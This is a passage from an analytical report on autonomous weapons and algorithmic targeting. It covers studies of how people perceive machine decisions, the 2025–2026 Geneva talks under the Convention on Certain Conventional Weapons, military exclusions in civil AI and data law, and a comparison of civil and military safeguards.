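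Binns and colleagues cannot show that machines dehumanise people more than humans do, because machines made all the decisions in their study. They also left out some standard questions about interpersonal treatment, such as whether people could express their views, partly because the questions seemed too human to apply to a computer. Their figures therefore measure how fair people thought the decisions were, not whether people felt treated with dignity.

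In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) varied whether a human or an AI made a medical decision, whether the result was good or bad for the patient, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or the allocation of a scarce resource, such as a ventilator. Participants saw the AI as dehumanising whatever the outcome, which is consistent with the argument. When they rated how respectfully the patient was treated, however, the decider mattered more for diagnoses and the result mattered more for scarce resources. Someone who needs a ventilator may care more about getting it than about who decides, which fits poorly with an argument that sets outcomes aside.

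Employment studies have found similar results. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made identical ones. It linked the difference to a belief that algorithms turn people into numbers and remove context, which closely matches steps 1 and 2. In four online studies by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, people in the role of job applicants rated hiring by an algorithm as less fair than hiring by a human, whether or not an algorithm helped the human.

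This last result is worrying because, if a human's presence is enough to reassure applicants, a company can make its process feel fairer by adding a reviewer who hardly looks at them.

These experiments show that many people share the intuition that an automated decision wrongs the person, but they don't show that the intuition is correct. The studies by Binns, Newman and Formosa also all came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and attitudes may have changed since then.

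### Callous users and a tolerant public

The evidence on callousness is thinner. *A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization's Construct Validity* questioned 503 Ukrainian combatants who had used lethal force. Those who felt more like emotionless instruments were more single-mindedly focused on killing and had stronger desires to commit war crimes. The survey measured how soldiers saw themselves, not what equipment they used, and it cannot establish which feeling came first. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons would erode moral restraint further by making killing more routine. Testing this claim would require comparing soldiers who use automated targeting with similar soldiers who don't. The Israeli personnel became warier of a machine's advice when a strike threatened many civilians. This is slight evidence against the claim, although no lives were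 at stake in that experiment.

Lushenko (2025) describes an experiment on whether technology makes the public accept more killing in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, an article published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Lushenko distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and arouses contempt, from mechanistic dehumanisation, also called digital dehumanisation, which likens them to objects or data and produces indifference.

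Lushenko's team surveyed a representative sample of Americans and repeated the survey in Israel. They varied whether the target of a drone strike was presented in words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. The article reports no results, only an expectation that likening people to objects through images (mechanistic dehumanisation) may affect support more than likening them to animals through words (animalistic dehumanisation). The design can test whether a machine's involvement changes public support. But if the survey always pairs animals with words and objects with pictures, the medium could explain any difference between the two kinds of dehumanisation.

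In earlier experiments by the same team, changing a target's skin colour, location, sex or role did not increase support for American drone strikes. Support was highest among people who were given none of these details. Lushenko takes this to suggest that knowing more about a target can reduce support, which would fit the fear that people accept killing more easily when the target is presented only as data. Alternatively, people given no details may have imagined a typical terrorist.

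Public opinion has some legal weight because of the Martens Clause. The clause, found in several treaties on the law of war, invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in situations the treaties do not cover. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) asks whether these principles and dictates allow computers to replace human decisions about the use of force. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that surveys often find opposition, while American experiments find that support depends on the context. Many of those experiments used terrorist targets, which may have raised approval.

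Even strong support for autonomous weapons would not prove that the public accepts more harm, because people may expect such weapons to kill fewer civilians. Researchers could test this better by asking one group how many civilian deaths they would accept from a drone with a human operator, and asking another group the same question about an autonomous drone.

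## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the safeguards of civil law

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 members, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement. The drafts address bias, automation bias and accountability, so they are good evidence of which civil concerns governments will accept in military rules. The group decides by consensus, so a few members can block or weaken a text that most others support.

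### What the December 2025 draft required

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out wording the group had provisionally agreed on. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in any of these steps. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters, or if it can be used only to damage objects.

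Lavender and Maven do not fit this description, because people approved the targets. The talks therefore leave out the military systems in this report most closely linked to civilian deaths. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem in the SCHUFA case by treating a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, but the Geneva draft has no such rule.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and operators should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

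These measures differ from human review in civil law. A commander might allow a weapon to attack up to four armoured vehicles within a 10-kilometre square over two hours. She has made a judgement about a kind of target, a place and a time, but nobody considers each vehicle before the weapon hits it. If the weapon mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle, only someone watching and able to intervene could prevent the attack.

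The draft says states should prevent and mitigate "unintended bias", including in data sets, as far as possible, but it does not specify which groups to compare or how much bias is acceptable. The word "unintended" may exclude deliberate choices, such as the Israeli officers' reported use of a target's sex as the only remaining check on his identity. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers wanted a closer link between algorithmic bias and the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

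A separate measure covers automation bias, which can arise even with weapons that need no approval for each target. A commander can trust a weapon too much when deciding where to send it, and an operator can fail to stop one that is behaving wrongly.

The draft is firmer on accountability than on bias and testing, where it says only that states "should" act. It says responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. It does not settle which person should answer for a mistake.

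### What the September report kept

The group met again from 31 August and adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Much of the argument that week was about whether the weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These words were missing from the December draft but were back by the summer. Pakistan argues for all four in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session. It says that commanders can judge a weapon's likely effects only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can hold someone accountable after an attack only if they can trace and explain what the system did.

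Russia considered the terms unclear. The United States said the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and Israel particularly objected to "traceable". Turkey argued that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a learning system, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". These objections to the wording are reasonable, but they are better reasons to define the terms than to delete them. A speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions of all four terms, according to the UN transcript of 3 September. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them.

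The chair had already removed "explainable" from that day's draft. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report also omits the other three words. The chair later said, in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and likely effects. The December draft required this understanding of operators and those in the chain of command. No version provided for an explanation to the person under attack or their family.

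The measures against bias probably stayed in the text. They were still in the draft on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the cuts. Their scope is less certain. The US had complained that they were not tied to the law of war, and wanted to limit them to bias that "may increase the risk" of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. That limit would make their purpose clearer, but it could miss bias that shifts risk from one group of civilians to another. For example, a weapon might wrongly attack five civilians from each of two ethnic groups and, after an update, ten from one group and none from the other. The risk to one group would have doubled, but the total risk to civilians would not have increased.

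No one seriously disputed the principle that machines cannot be accountable, but states disagreed about what people must do. By 3 September the draft no longer specified investigation and reporting as the purpose of states' internal mechanisms. Russia wanted states only to be "encouraged" to have such mechanisms, while the US and Britain preferred "need to". The chair says the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but after it was adopted, France listed putting accountability into practice among the subjects that still needed work.

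Turkey was unusually direct about individual responsibility. It accepted that people can be criminally responsible for war crimes, but said the law was unsettled where a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. In such a case, it is difficult to establish which individual is responsible, and on what facts. This difficulty is close to the responsibility gap that Sparrow described. The chair answered that this was exactly why the text included traceability, predictability and reliability, but by the end of the week all three terms were no longer in it.

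The chair also removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some states rejected the binding word "shall" in it, and he thought replacing it with "should" might weaken existing obligations. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The references to ethical considerations were the closest the text came to the dignity argument.

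The phrase about human control also changed, to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" before both "control" and "judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the US among the states that weakened the text, and the transcripts support this. Russia sought to delete the paragraph on design, and both countries objected to a provision on reviewing modified weapons. Turkey had also asked to delete the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons, and Israel supported the US proposal to delete the one on predictability and traceability.

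The definition held up better. Before the report was adopted, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the UN transcript of 4 September. A manufacturer could not avoid it by saying that a weapon's main purpose was surveillance. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a general class of targets, such as tanks. A system that chooses its targets from a class is autonomous under the text.

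### Two more years

The convention's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The US and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

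Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

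The result is still stronger than that of the previous conference, in 2021, which gave the experts ten days to "consider proposals". In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law. By September 2026, it counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

But a majority is not enough under a consensus rule. In 2021 Human Rights Watch suggested a separate treaty, like those banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Russia, India and South Korea want to keep the subject within the convention, and South Africa, which favours negotiations, also warned against moving it elsewhere. States that want strict rules could agree on them more quickly on their own, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

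### Whether existing law is enough

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argues that international law already applies fully to these weapons, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that autonomy can significantly reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also put on record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data.

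The US is more willing to add detail. It wants the experts to work out how existing rules apply and which measures help states comply. It also wants subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It has argued that some proposed prohibitions would duplicate existing ones.

The best argument that existing law is enough is that it already forbids the worst uses. A weapon that cannot be used in line with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution is unlawful now. New rules could do harm if they were narrower than the existing ones, because states might treat anything left out as permitted.

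But these duties are general and do not specify how large an area a weapon may search, how often its software needs testing or what records it must keep. Switzerland asked how an attacker could comply with the law without being able to predict a weapon's effects. If the law already implies that these effects must be predictable, an explicit rule would make it easier to identify a breach before anyone was killed. Turkey's doubts about individual responsibility are also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough.

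CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommended that the Geneva talks concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks instead of on processes such as human control. This would let states consider autonomy's benefits as well as its risks. For instance, a weapon with no crew does not have to fire first to protect itself. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians in otherwise similar attacks, a rule that kept them out of use would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporting this argument requires evidence from actual attacks, which armies rarely publish. Even if a weapon reduced civilian deaths on average, that would not justify using it in places where it performs badly.

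The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits that would preserve some of the benefits of autonomous weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can become a lawful target because of its use, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to switch to civilian use. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

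Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people, partly because it does not think mitigation is an adequate answer to racism, sexism and discrimination against disabled people. Before the November conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria also says that further discussion without a negotiating mandate will not resolve the remaining disputes. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a limit on bias, since nobody would have to measure error rates in a war. But it would also rule out any anti-personnel weapon that later proved more accurate than soldiers.

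### Military exclusions in civil law

Civil law will not supply the missing rules while the talks continue. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The November conference did not settle whether that framework will include any binding rules written for autonomous weapons.

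The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a police force adopts a system built for an army, the Act applies to that use. Selling a language model to a defence ministry as well as to the public does not exempt the model from the Act, although the ministry's military use is excluded.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention requires states to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but it excludes "matters relating to national defence". States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations.

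Data protection law has similar limits. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, or what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. British law lets the armed forces set aside many data rights, including those on automated decisions, where defence or national security requires it.

Removing these exclusions would not be enough to make data protection law suitable for war. That law covers information about identifiable people, while an autonomous weapon may respond to a heat signature without identifying anyone. Lavender's scores were about named individuals, so they are closer to the data that the GDPR was written for. But the GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, so even if it applied, a man's right to see his score would end when a strike killed him, and his family would not inherit that right under the GDPR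 itself.

Human rights law has no such general exclusion and, as Human Rights Watch points out, applies in both peace and war. It is especially important for policing, which the Geneva texts barely address because they deal with armed conflict. However, states disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people they attack abroad.

### Six safeguards compared

Armies do have safeguards of their own. The table compares the main civil protections with their nearest military counterparts.

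| Safeguard | Who holds it in civil life | Nearest military counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person affected, usually when an organisation collects their data or decides | A warning to civilians before an attack, unless circumstances do not permit it | Notice that software selected the target |
| Explanation | The person affected, with a regulator or court deciding disputes over trade secrets | Training and understandable displays for operators | An account for victims, their families or the public |
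| Challenge | The person affected, through the organisation, a regulator or a court | Officers' checks on the target; surrender | Someone to speak for the target before the attack |
| Human review | The person affected, who can ask an employee with authority to reconsider | A commander who limits the mission, or an operator who can stop it | With autonomous weapons, a human decision about each target |
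| Audit | Regulators and courts, sometimes helped by researchers or journalists | Legal reviews of new weapons, testing and government auditors | Regular access for independent outsiders |
| Remedy | The person affected, who may get a correction, their job back or damages | Internal investigations and payments by the state | A dependable right to compensation, and any way to reverse a death |

In civil life, most of these protections belong to the person affected, who can use them against the organisation, while the military versions mostly belong to the armed forces. For example, an operator's training may well prevent mistakes, but a civilian cannot demand it or find out whether it took place.

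Surrender is the main exception, and the closest a target comes to challenging the decision. A fighter can make it unlawful to continue the attack by surrendering, but this protects him only if the attacker notices. A weapon that cannot recognise a white flag therefore removes the one safeguard he could use himself.

Legal reviews are the closest equivalent to a civil audit, but they have two weaknesses. The duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which some states, including Turkey, have not joined. The software may also change after the lawyers have approved it. The December draft asked for new reviews of significant modifications, but France and the US say the question needs more work. Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model passed tests on past applications and then performed badly on new ones. A weapon moved from a desert to a city could also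 perform badly, even if its software stays the same.

### What changes in war

In 2022 Automated Decision Research argued that governments' concerns about civil automation validate the same concerns about weapons. The Geneva drafts support this claim better than the evidence available then, because in them governments discussed bias, automation bias and accountability in relation to weapons. This does not mean that civil safeguards will work in war, and five differences between civil and military use affect whether they can.

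Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to applying these safeguards to armies. An army that published the features its software looks for would help fighters avoid detection. But companies also have secrets, and under the EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling a regulator or court examines them and decides what the person may see. Armies could similarly open their systems to inspectors with security clearance. The US already does something like this. Government auditors criticised the Pentagon's target database in 2020 despite its secrecy, but the Pentagon had not fixed the problem by the time of the strike on the school in Minab six years later.

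A stronger reason to treat war differently is that the enemy tries to deceive the army. Loan applicants may also try to improve their scores, but an enemy may jam communications as well. If fighters learned that a weapon never attacks ambulances, some might travel in them, and if the army then removed the protection, real patients would be in more danger. A detailed public explanation could therefore harm the civilians it was meant to help. Jamming also weakens human control, since an operator cannot stop a weapon that cannot receive her signal. Limits on time and area still work if they are built into the weapon before launch.

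Because death is irreversible, the safeguards have to come before an attack. Suppose a civil system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors beforehand, leaving 35, and appeals later correct 60 per cent of those, leaving 14. If the decisions are lethal attacks, there are no appeals, so all 35 errors stand. To get down to 14, the reviewers would have to catch 72 per cent of the errors. The physicians who reviewed CORA's answers caught about a third of the errors. An army that copied the civil procedure without the appeals would need much better reviewers, a more accurate system or far fewer attacks.

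The law of war also permits killing, which changes what fairness can mean. A bank should not refuse a customer for being foreign, but an army may attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the other side, so it makes no sense to demand that a weapon select soldiers from both sides at equal rates. The relevant comparison is among people the army may not target, such as civilian men and women in the same town, or civilians who use wheelchairs and those who do not. An army may also lawfully cause some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, if they are not excessive. Removing every false positive would therefore not remove all harm to civilians, although it would remove wrongful accusations in a fraud system.

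Armies often do not find out whether they hit the right target. Suppose an army carries out 200 strikes, can investigate only 40 of them on the ground, and finds that two hit the wrong target. The error rate among those 40 is 5 per cent. The rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the other 160 all hit the right target, to 81 per cent, if none did. The extremes are unlikely, but the strikes an army can investigate may differ from the rest, perhaps because they took place in areas it already controlled. Investigating a random sample of strikes would give a far better estimate, but it would require access to places where fighting may still be going on and help from survivors who have little reason to trust their attackers.
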